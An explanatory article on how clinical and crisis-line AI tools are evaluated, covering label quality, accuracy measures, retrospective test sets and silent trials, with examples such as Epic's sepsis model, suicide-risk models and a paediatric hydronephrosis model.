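# Testing Clinical and Crisis-Support AI with Human Reviewers: Past Cases, Silent Trials and Agreement with Labels

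## What the tools do, where their labels come from, and the terms used to test them

Hospitals and crisis lines use artificial intelligence (AI) to help staff notice people who need attention, such as a patient who may be getting sicker or a texter who may be thinking of suicide. Researchers test these tools by comparing their output with answers that people supplied. Often the answer is the *original label*, the category or diagnosis that staff recorded during ordinary work. It is usually one person's unreviewed judgment. A study's *reference standard* is whatever answer the researchers treat as correct when they score the tool.

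Original labels can be wrong, so when a tool and a label disagree, someone has to look at the case again. Reviewers sometimes side with the tool, as crisis responders (the trained volunteers and professionals who answer people contacting a crisis line) did at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people. A better tool would produce that result, but so would careless labels, an unusual selection of cases, or a review that nudges people towards the tool. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the tools do, how labels are made and what the accuracy figures measure.

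### Two tasks

One task is to identify conversations that suggest suicide risk. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, trained a neural network on 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the western United States. The network takes all the messages in a conversation, each marked as the client's or the counsellor's, and outputs a probability that the conversation was "higher risk". The team used 80% of the conversations for training, 10% for tuning and the remaining 10% as a *retrospective test set*, meaning past cases kept out of training and used to score the tool. They also tracked how the probability changed as messages accumulated, which is closer to what a live alert would need.

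Hospital tools predict a diagnosis or whether a patient will deteriorate. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology policy office, defines predictive AI as any statistical or machine-learning method that classifies people or gives them a risk score. It found that, by that definition, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. According to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review), the most common use was predicting risk in admitted patients.

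A typical example is a sepsis model from the medical records company Epic. Sepsis is the body's dysregulated and sometimes fatal response to infection. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model's second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Every 15 minutes, the model used each adult patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The score only ranks patients, so a 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

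Other tools write text instead of producing a score. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that these tools need a different kind of testing, because a language model can answer the same query differently each time.

### Two senses of "human in the loop"

Developers often reassure people that a tool keeps a "human in the loop", which can mean that people judged the tool during testing or that people check and act on its output in use. The Aselo project involved both. Aselo is an open-source contact-centre platform that the nonprofit Tech Matters built for helplines. Crisis Text Line, a US-based texting service, acquired Aselo in August 2026, when 25 helplines in 19 countries were using it (Crisis Text Line, 2026).

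The developers' account, Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*, first describes a pilot of four styles of AI-written conversation summary. Human raters scored the summaries for accuracy and usefulness, and preferred the longer, more structured ones. In the feature that followed, a counsellor clicks a button, gets a three-paragraph summary of the conversation and can edit it. Unlike the raters, who were measuring the tool, the counsellor has to catch mistakes before they enter someone's file.

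During the beta test, the same counsellors rated and edited the summaries. They rated about 60% of them and called 81% of those "very accurate". They edited some summaries but often left them largely unchanged. Tech Matters takes this as an early sign that the feature preserves human judgement, and it may be. But a counsellor may leave a summary unchanged because it is good or because the next caller is waiting, and a count of edits doesn't show which. Raters' approval in a pilot is also poor evidence that the feature preserves judgement, because it doesn't measure how many errors a busy user will catch. Published guidance gives little help. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) surveyed 46 frameworks and found that only about a quarter addressed human oversight.

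### How original labels arise

After each conversation at Kids Help Phone, volunteers tag it with one or more issues. The organisation uses the tags to monitor its service, improve quality and do research. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the tagging as time-consuming and difficult, because one conversation often covers several overlapping problems. The volunteers had 19 tags to choose from. The researchers worked with experienced responders to expand the list to 39 and cover concerns that the old list missed.

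SafeUT's counsellors are licensed or licence-eligible social workers, so their labels should be better than most. But Broadbent and colleagues warn that text counsellors often handle several clients at once and fill in the risk rating afterwards, when the next texter already needs a reply. They may miss a sign of risk, or notice it and forget to record it.

The categories themselves also cause problems. One helpline on Aselo has 163, and its counsellors choose up to three per contact. In the Tech Matters account, counsellors said they mostly use a few familiar categories and ignore the rest, so such a list doesn't overwhelm them. Across helplines, about two-thirds of all labels came from the ten most used categories. Counsellors did find it hard to remember how similar categories differ and to navigate long lists kept for reporting. An original label therefore depends partly on what the caller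 said and partly on which categories the counsellor keeps in mind.

A model that found the right rare category would score lower wherever the counsellor had settled for a familiar one. Tech Matters asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick the top three issues from transcripts, and compared it with a rule that always picks the three most common labels without looking at the conversation. The model beat the rule at two of three helplines. At the third, the rule matched the counsellors' labels at least as well as the model did. Tech Matters has since paused its AI work on categories to redesign the categories with the helplines.

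Hospital labels often come from billing. For *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025) had trained physicians review 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals. The physicians found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis, but only 30.7% of such cases carried the billing code for it. Cases were missed in both documentation and coding. Clinicians had written the word "sepsis" in only half of these patients' charts, and the code appeared in 56.2% of the charts with the word and 5.5% of those without it. Sicker patients were more likely to get the code, so the missing codes are not random, and a tool trained on these codes would mostly learn what severe, obvious sepsis looks like.

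### What a label can stand for

Some labels state an observable fact that anyone with the record can check, such as whether a texter wrote that they had taken pills or whether a blood test passed a threshold. Others record an expert's judgement, such as that a caller's risk is "moderate". A third kind records a later outcome, such as a suicide attempt or a biopsy result. "Suicide risk" can refer to any of these, which causes much confusion. SafeUT's network learned from counsellors' ratings, so it predicts the rating a counsellor would give. Its high scores are not evidence that it can predict suicide attempts, because the researchers did not use attempts as labels.

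Sepsis labels fall in between, because they combine facts with judgement. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* points out that sepsis has no confirmatory test, so committees define it by combinations of laboratory values and clinical signs, and the combination they choose depends on the definition's purpose. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The one common in research yielded 5,832 cases, the one for public health surveillance 3,881, and the one based on US hospital quality reporting 2,366. Experts can also decide case by case. In the hospital programme behind *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a specialist unit judged each suspected case within hours of detection.

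Suicide risk is even harder to verify. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancerous when a doctor examined it, but no comparable test exists for suicide risk, because risk is a probability. Someone correctly rated as high risk may still survive, perhaps because a counsellor intervened. An interview cannot settle the matter either. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reports that roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them, that the intensity of such thoughts fluctuates, and that 11 to 17% of respondents recalled neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt.

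Expert judgement of suicide risk can differ widely from outcomes. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined 269,374 clinical evaluations, 144 of which were followed by suicide within 30 days. Clinicians had rated the short-term risk as low in 73 of those 144. They had rated it as high in about 19,180 evaluations, 24 of which were followed by suicide within 30 days. The ratings had some predictive value, since suicide was about three times as likely after a high rating as after a low one, and treatment may have prevented some deaths in the high group. But a tool that reproduced these clinicians' ratings perfectly would also rate the risk as low in the 73 cases they did.

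### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 conversations, and 150 of them are higher risk according to the reference standard. The *base rate*, the share of cases in which the condition is present, is then 15%. The numbers below are invented but close to SafeUT's.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 93 | 60 | 153 |
| Tool does not flag | 57 | 790 | 847 |
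| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 93 of 150, or 62%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 790 of 850, or 93%. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 93 of 153, or 61%. *F1* combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into their harmonic mean:

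F1 = 2 × (0.62 × 0.61) / (0.62 + 0.61) ≈ 0.61

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging everyone. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 88% here, but this overstates how well the tool works, because a tool that never flagged anyone would reach 85%.

All of these figures depend on a cut-off. The tool produces a score, and somebody decides how high it must be to raise a flag. The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every possible cut-off at once. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a particular cut-off. SafeUT's network had an AUC of 0.90 and a simpler model based on word frequencies had 0.88, but at the cut-offs used,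 the network caught 62% of the higher-risk conversations and the simpler model caught 40%.

The base rate matters most for positive predictive value. Keep the same 150 cases, sensitivity and specificity, but spread the cases among 10,000 conversations. False alarms rise from 60 to about 695, and positive predictive value drops from 61% to 12%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

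Teismann and colleagues quote an extreme case in which a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is applied to the whole US population. With a suicide rate of 13 per 100,000, its positive predictive value would be 1.3%. Real tools are far less accurate. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies whose labels were suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Specificity was 91 to 95% and sensitivity 45 to 82%, but positive predictive value was only 6 to 17%.

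None of these measures corrects for agreement by chance, so researchers use statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha to do that. Every cell of the table is also counted as if the reference standard were correct. If the tool caught a risk that the counsellor missed, the conversation counts as a false positive. The choice of definition can also change the results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 for the same sepsis scores on the same patients, depending on which of the three definitions of sepsis they used.

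### The usual order of testing

In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) proposed testing medical AI in phases, as drugs are tested, and later proposals are broadly similar. Developers first score the tool on past cases, ideally including some from other hospitals. The next phase is a *silent trial*, in which the tool runs on new cases in its intended setting but staff do not see its output. Experts then review the output. After that, a few staff use the tool live, and finally a randomised trial compares care with and without it.

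Expert review has the least settled place in this order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes six stages and *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* describes a similar pathway, but neither lists expert review as a separate stage. Teams can do it whenever they have output to show. It can be a *blind review*, where experts judge a case without seeing the tool's output, or an *open review*, where they see the output and say whether they agree.

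Few tools reach the end of the sequence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome patients would experience, such as survival or serious illness. The search relied on trial registration numbers in the agency's summaries, so it probably missed some trials, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion that few devices are tested this way.

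## Tests on past cases

Testing usually begins with old records, because a hospital or helpline already has thousands of them and a mistake on an old record harms nobody. A tool's score on a retrospective test set depends partly on how the developers chose the cases, so two teams could give the same tool very different scores without either making an error.

### How a test set takes shape

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices in unusual detail. The researchers worked with Embrace, which runs Lebanon's national suicide prevention lifeline. Its operators use a standard interview, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, to ask callers about five levels of suicidal thinking, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan. The researchers counted a call as high risk if the operator had recorded any of the top three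 levels, which involve a method, some intent to act, or a plan. They trained language models to predict that label from the call's transcript, in Arabic or machine-translated English.

The team started with 987 transcripts and could use 383. They included only calls of five to ten minutes, which removed wrong numbers and hang-ups but also the longest conversations. Another 442 transcripts had no label because they matched no operator record. The team dropped 17 more because their duplicate records conflicted, and others because the operator had left too many answers blank or the translation was incomplete.

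These choices are defensible, but they affect the score. When two records of one call conflict, the call may well have been hard to judge, and dropping hard calls makes the test easier. Calls with some blank answers stayed in if any recorded answer was positive, and were dropped if every recorded answer was negative and a blank could have changed the category. This rule avoids labelling a risky call as safe, but slightly raises the share of high-risk calls. Nobody knows how the 442 unlabelled calls would have affected the score.

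Next, the researchers randomly put 80% of the calls in the training set and 20% in the test set, keeping the share of high-risk calls at 30% in both. A random split draws the training and test calls from the same months, operators and version of the form, so it can't show how well the model performs when any of these change. No call appears in both sets, but a repeat caller might, because the helpline is anonymous.

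A time-based split avoids some of this by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's sepsis model on hospital encounters from early 2023 and tested it on encounters from March to August 2024. Such a test doesn't show whether a model works at other hospitals, and *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* rates a framework as inadequate if it accepts a split of one dataset as proof that a tool will work elsewhere. The criticism is fair for a tool that a company sells unchanged to many hospitals, but later patients at the same hospital are arguably a more relevant test for a model that each hospital retrains on its own records.

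The helpline's high-risk test set had 60 calls, 18 of them high risk. The best model, which used the English translations, found 16 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42, for a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 86%. With so few positives, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 67% to 97%. The other four large language models that the team trained on the English text found between 50% and 78% of the same 18 calls. Choosing the best model by its test score favours models that scored well by chance, so this one would probably do somewhat worse on another 60 calls. Ma and colleagues therefore chose not to compare the models statistically.

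Operators ask the scale's questions during the call, so many transcripts probably contain the caller's answers, and the model may partly be repeating the operator's assessment. One use the researchers suggest is reminding operators to complete an assessment they have skipped, but the test set contains no calls without a recorded assessment, because those calls had no label.

### Rare cases and the base rate

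If one conversation in 200 is a true case, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five. Missing one of them would lower measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points, so the sample is far too small for a precise estimate. Researchers therefore often add positive cases to the test set until they have enough. This is a sensible way to estimate sensitivity if the added cases resemble those the tool will be used on, but they may not. In the German hospitals, for example, a test set built by searching for the sepsis billing code would over-represent the sickest patients and make sensitivity look too high.

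Even with perfectly representative positives, adding them inflates positive predictive value. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and compare 10,000 cases from an enriched set with 10,000 from ordinary work:

| | 32% positive | 0.5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 3,200 | 50 |
| True cases flagged | 2,880 | 45 |
| False alarms | 680 | 995 |
| Positive predictive value | 2,880 / 3,560 = 81% | 45 / 1,040 = 4% |

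The tool is equally good at telling cases from non-cases in both columns. In the first, four of every five flags are right, and in the second, about one in 23 is. F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.08. Odds make the reason easier to see:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. At a base rate of 32%, the odds of a true case rise from 0.47 to 4.2. At 0.5%, they rise from 0.005 to 0.045, so a true case is still very unlikely. Readers can correct an enriched score this way if they know the sensitivity, the specificity and the real base rate. A study that reports only F1 or precision from an enriched set leaves out figures they need to do this.

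The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of patients changes, and often they don't. Dutta and colleagues found that the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.89 over all encounters under the definition common in research. But 68% of those encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy, and the overall figure includes many comparisons like that. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

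A test set can also be harder than everyday work, and one crisis-message detector scored higher in live use than on past cases.

### The Epic sepsis model since 2021

The best-known retrospective test of a hospital tool examined the first version of this model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the records of more than 38,000 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. Patient Safety Solutions reported a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the cut-off the researchers examined. The positive predictive value was 12%, and the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of inpatients. MedCity News (2021) misread the AUC as meaning that the model classified 63% of patients correctly. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told the outlet that the model "only had minimal benefit above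 usual clinical practice".

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The team and Epic also dated the onset of sepsis differently.

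Onset matters because a prediction is useful only if it comes before doctors have recognized the problem. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues report that Kamran and colleagues found its AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. Cull and colleagues, who used diagnosis codes as labels, found an AUC of 0.83. The hospitals also differed, so the labels and timing may not explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only one of these numbers could have badly misjudged the product.

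Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after it went live, while the old version ran in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13 to 26%, about twice the old version's. That cut-off was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's cut-off could get far more alerts than expected or miss far more patients.

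The improvement is real, but the exclusions make it look larger than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the figure was 30%, counting those patients as missed would cut sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the algorithm, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the alerts should count them, because they had sepsis and the model gave no usable warning.

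The figures above count each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues instead counted each alert and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every true one. The labels can also be wrong, because the definition of sepsis requires that someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as a non-case, and a correct alert on that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert may also prompt the orders that later make it count as correct, but the team found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

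Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live prediction, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Simulated patients with known answers

Another drawback of testing on an ordinary record is that it contains the results of the tests doctors chose to order, so the tool benefits from their judgment. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, deals with this by making the tool ask for information. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the method. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave each case file to a language model called the Gatekeeper. A doctor or an AI system then questioned the Gatekeeper, ordered tests, and decided when to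 give a diagnosis. MAI-DxO does this by simulating a panel of experts who discuss what to do next.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park Jeong-min (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the journal cases.

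These are large differences, and the reference standard is much stronger than an operator's tick on a form, since each journal case comes with an established diagnosis. But the selection of cases limits the result. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a system that readily suspects rare diseases has an advantage that it would lose in a clinic where most patients have colds or back pain. If every patient in a set has something to find, the test also can't show how often the system would find something in a healthy person. Park adds that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, and the study didn't compare the system with either. And because the journal had already published the cases, some may have been in the underlying models' training data, in which case they were not new to the models.

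EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish anything about patient outcomes. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### What a good score establishes

A good retrospective score shows that the tool can reproduce a particular reference standard on cases like those in the test set. Retrospective tests are useful mainly for ruling out bad tools, because if a model can't match the labels on tidy past cases, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a busy ward.

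A retrospective score doesn't show whether the labels were right. If operators mislabel one call in ten, a perfect tool would score only 90%, and a tool that scored 95% must be repeating some of their mistakes. When reviewers sided with the tool over the original labels, as they did with the Kids Help Phone test set, the retrospective score had counted some answers they preferred as errors.

It also leaves open how the tool will do on unselected cases. Before any helpline uses their model, Ma and colleagues want it tested on consecutive calls as they arrive, and they want staff to have an estimate of how many extra reviews it would create each week. Suppose a helpline takes 1,000 calls a week and 5% are high risk. With the sensitivity and specificity from the 60 test calls, the model would flag about 180 calls, and about 44 of those would be high risk. The 5% is a guess, though, and the test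 set can't supply the real rate because the researchers built it to be 30% positive.

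## Silent trials: running the tool without showing its output

A silent trial tests a tool on people as they arrive, rather than on cases that researchers picked. Staff don't see the output, so the tool's mistakes can't affect anyone's care. Kids Help Phone and several hospitals have tested tools this way.

### The steps

The team first freezes the model, keeping the software, its settings and the cut-off for raising a flag the same until the trial ends. Otherwise the result would be an average over several tools, and staff might not end up using any of them. If something has to change, the team can split the trial in two. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial split this way at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where a suicide-risk model ran silently from June 2019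 to April 2020. In the first five months, the predicted probabilities didn't match how often patients attempted suicide. The team had expected this, because suicide attempts made up one in five of the training cases but only about one in 900 of the live ones. They used data from those five months to correct the probabilities and data from the next five to check the correction.

Next, the team connects the model to live data. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford Health Care in California does this. Models there are trained on a de-identified research copy of the hospital's records, but live predictions have to use the working database, which stores the same facts differently, so someone has to match each input between the two. Each prediction also needs a trigger, which can be an event, such as a doctor clicking to order a blood test, or a timer that runs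 the model for everyone on a ward every 15 minutes. The choice of trigger determines which patients the tool scores, and if they differ from the patients in the earlier test set, the two results aren't comparable.

The Stanford system saves each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the input values, which helps the team find out later why a prediction was wrong. A good log also records failures, such as patients who never got a score and scores that came too late to be useful. Leaving out these cases makes a tool look better than it is, as the exclusions did for Epic's sepsis model.

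A medical records system can show the tool's score in a patient list, a chart or an inbox, so someone should log in as an ordinary user and check that it appears in none of them. Whoever supplies the reference labels shouldn't see the output either, because it may sway them towards agreeing with it.

The labels usually come later than the predictions. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, Stanford's software checks for a new admission after the 30 days are over. At Vanderbilt, researchers searched for diagnosis codes for suicide attempts, then read those charts to check whether the patients had intended to die. More than 90% of the coded attempts were real. But the researchers read charts only where a code existed, so an attempt that nobody coded, or that was treated at another hospital, counted as no attempt.

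Finally, the team compares predictions with labels and decides whether to go ahead. It should write down its criteria before the trial starts, for example a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of alerts per shift, because afterwards it's easy to justify accepting a disappointing result. Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results and found that live performance differed from the estimates on past cases. They recommend basing the final decision on the live figures where possible.

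### Why a later batch of stored records isn't enough

A simpler option is to wait a few months, export the new records and score them all at once, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model. This can reveal changes over time, but it doesn't test the live data feed, and it can easily get the timing wrong because the stored records are already complete. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory files the result at 9:30. If the stored record lists the result under 8:00, a model scoring the record as of 8:05 will use a result that wasn't available until 9:30.

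Corbin and colleagues point to the related mistake of choosing test cases by a rule that nobody could apply at the moment of prediction. The Lebanese helpline study, for example, included only calls of five to ten minutes. That rule is fine for a tool that processes the transcript after the call, but it can't be applied to a tool that runs during the call, because the call's final length isn't known yet.

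A team can combine the two tests by scoring the same patients live and then again from stored records. If the live scores are less accurate than the scores from records, the data feed or the timing is probably at fault. If both sets of scores are less accurate than those in the original test, the patients or the way doctors treat them has probably changed.

### The hydronephrosis model

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found a fault of this kind. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. In many infants it goes away, but others have an obstruction and need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every few months for years, and sometimes add tests that are painful and involve radiation. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) aimed to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would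 need surgery.

Researchers trained a model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, setting aside a random fifth for testing. It did well on that fifth. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on scans from new clinic visits, while the clinical team treated the children as usual and didn't see the predictions. This research team later looked up which children had surgery. On these 523 scans, the model did no better than chance. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

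The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. And the original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. The researchers tried one fix after another:

| Version of the model | Test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
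| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With images also re-saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Also retrained on the first silent trial's scans | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Nearly all of the recovery came from changing the file format, although Kwong and colleagues' summary credits it to correcting all three problems. With the images re-saved, a version of the model that ignored age and side did about as well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.92 in the two silent trials. Testing on a later batch of stored records could have missed the problem. If the researchers had exported the new images the same way as the old ones, the files would have been JPEGs again, and the model would have looked fine until the clinic started using it.

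The team kept trying fixes on one dataset until one worked, so the 0.85 from that dataset isn't an independent result. The 0.91 is more convincing because it comes from 711 scans that the team hadn't used before. But those scans came from only 202 children, and the analysis treated each scan as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence. The label is also imperfect, because whether a child has surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

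Only 75 of the 711 scans showed a kidney that needed surgery, so at the chosen cut-off about four in five flags would have been false alarms. But of the roughly 345 scans the model left unflagged, only about two were true cases. The tool may therefore be more useful for sparing children invasive tests than for deciding whom to operate on.

### Smaller drops in London and Tennessee

Most failures are less dramatic. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, to help plan beds. The model uses data from the first day of a heart patient's admission to predict whether the child will stay for up to three days or for longer. On past cases from 2021 to 2023, it was right 88% of the time. The team then ran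 it silently on all 1,052 admissions to the heart services between January and June 2024, storing the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, and its accuracy fell to 77.6%.

Rigny and colleagues call this consistent with the earlier result, but the error rate almost doubled, from 12% to 22%. A change in the mix of patients explains little of the increase, because sensitivity fell for both long stays (from 91% to 82%) and short ones (from 79% to 70%). By a rough calculation from these figures, about 63% of the stays in the silent trial were long, so always predicting a long stay would have been right about that often. At 78% accuracy, the model was still useful, but a hospital that had set a minimum of 80% beforehand would have had to stop.

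Timing may be part of the reason. When the researchers prepared the past cases, they assumed that each child's diagnosis codes were available on the first day, since most patients arrive with a diagnosis from another hospital. If staff added some codes later, the test on past cases gave the model information it wouldn't have had live. The live model also made its predictions on admission, when the first day's data may have been incomplete. Patients or clinical practice may also have changed between 2023 and 2024, and the published results can't separate these explanations.

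The AUC of Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model fell by a similar amount, from 0.90 in training to 0.80 live, and it varied widely between departments. It was 0.84 for adult inpatients, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54 in the psychiatric service, where the model was barely better than guessing. Walsh and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble telling psychiatric patients apart because they share many of the risk factors it relies on, and that good psychiatric care may prevent some of the attempts it predicts. The silent trial gave the hospital grounds to keep the model out of psychiatry while considering it elsewhere.

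### What silent trials usually leave out

Researchers don't agree on what a silent trial should include. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) covers 75 articles published from 2015 to 2025, selected from 891 found in three databases. The studies used different names for the method and gave different reasons for using it. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and positive predictive value. Far fewer reported checking the tool's output against what was clinically true of the patients, and some of those checked much more thoroughly than others. Few discussed how staff would interact with the tool.

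The lack of checking is a serious gap because researchers can calculate an AUC from whatever label is in the record. Even a live silent trial with well-hidden output and careful logging can end up measuring agreement with a carelessly entered billing code. The published trials may also overstate how well these tools perform, since a hospital that drops a tool after a silent trial has little reason to publish the results.

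*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent search, with stricter criteria, that included only 18 studies of clinical AI after the development stage. It too describes the concept of a silent phase as unsettled.

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, announced CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), an international group that plans to write guidance on silent trials. They argue that hospitals run too few silent trials and measure only accuracy in them. A hospital could use the same trial to test data security, choose the cut-off for an alert, check whether the tool fits into the working day and works equally well for different groups of local patients, and ask patients what they think.

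Several of the hydronephrosis researchers belong to CANAIRI, and their trial included much of this. They timed the software, which took under a minute per prediction, and surveyed 44 families. They also reported sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup, but some subgroups were tiny. The 100% sensitivity for girls came from only six scans, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 61%. A local fairness check is a good idea, but it can require a much larger silent trial than measuring overall accuracy does.

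McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The case for this is good in large hospitals, because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another and a silent trial is a safe way to find out. Smaller services would struggle to meet the requirements that Kwong and colleagues list, which include enough patients, AI expertise and a place to store the data. Rare outcomes make a trial harder still. Vanderbilt scored 77,973 patients over ten months and recorded 129 suicide attempts by 85 people, so a service a tenth of that size would have needed years to record as many.

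### Consent

Vanderbilt's ethics board let a model estimate suicide risk for those 77,973 patients without their consent, because asking everyone across a health system was infeasible. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Data Procurement and Consent* that US rules for federally funded research allow such a waiver if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. Great Ormond Street used only anonymised routine data, for which its ethical approval didn't require individual consent.

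The argument for running silent trials without consent is that nobody treating the patient sees the output, so the main risk is to privacy. Asking for consent could also bias the results, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse or are too ill to answer, and the hospital wants to know how the tool performs on all patients.

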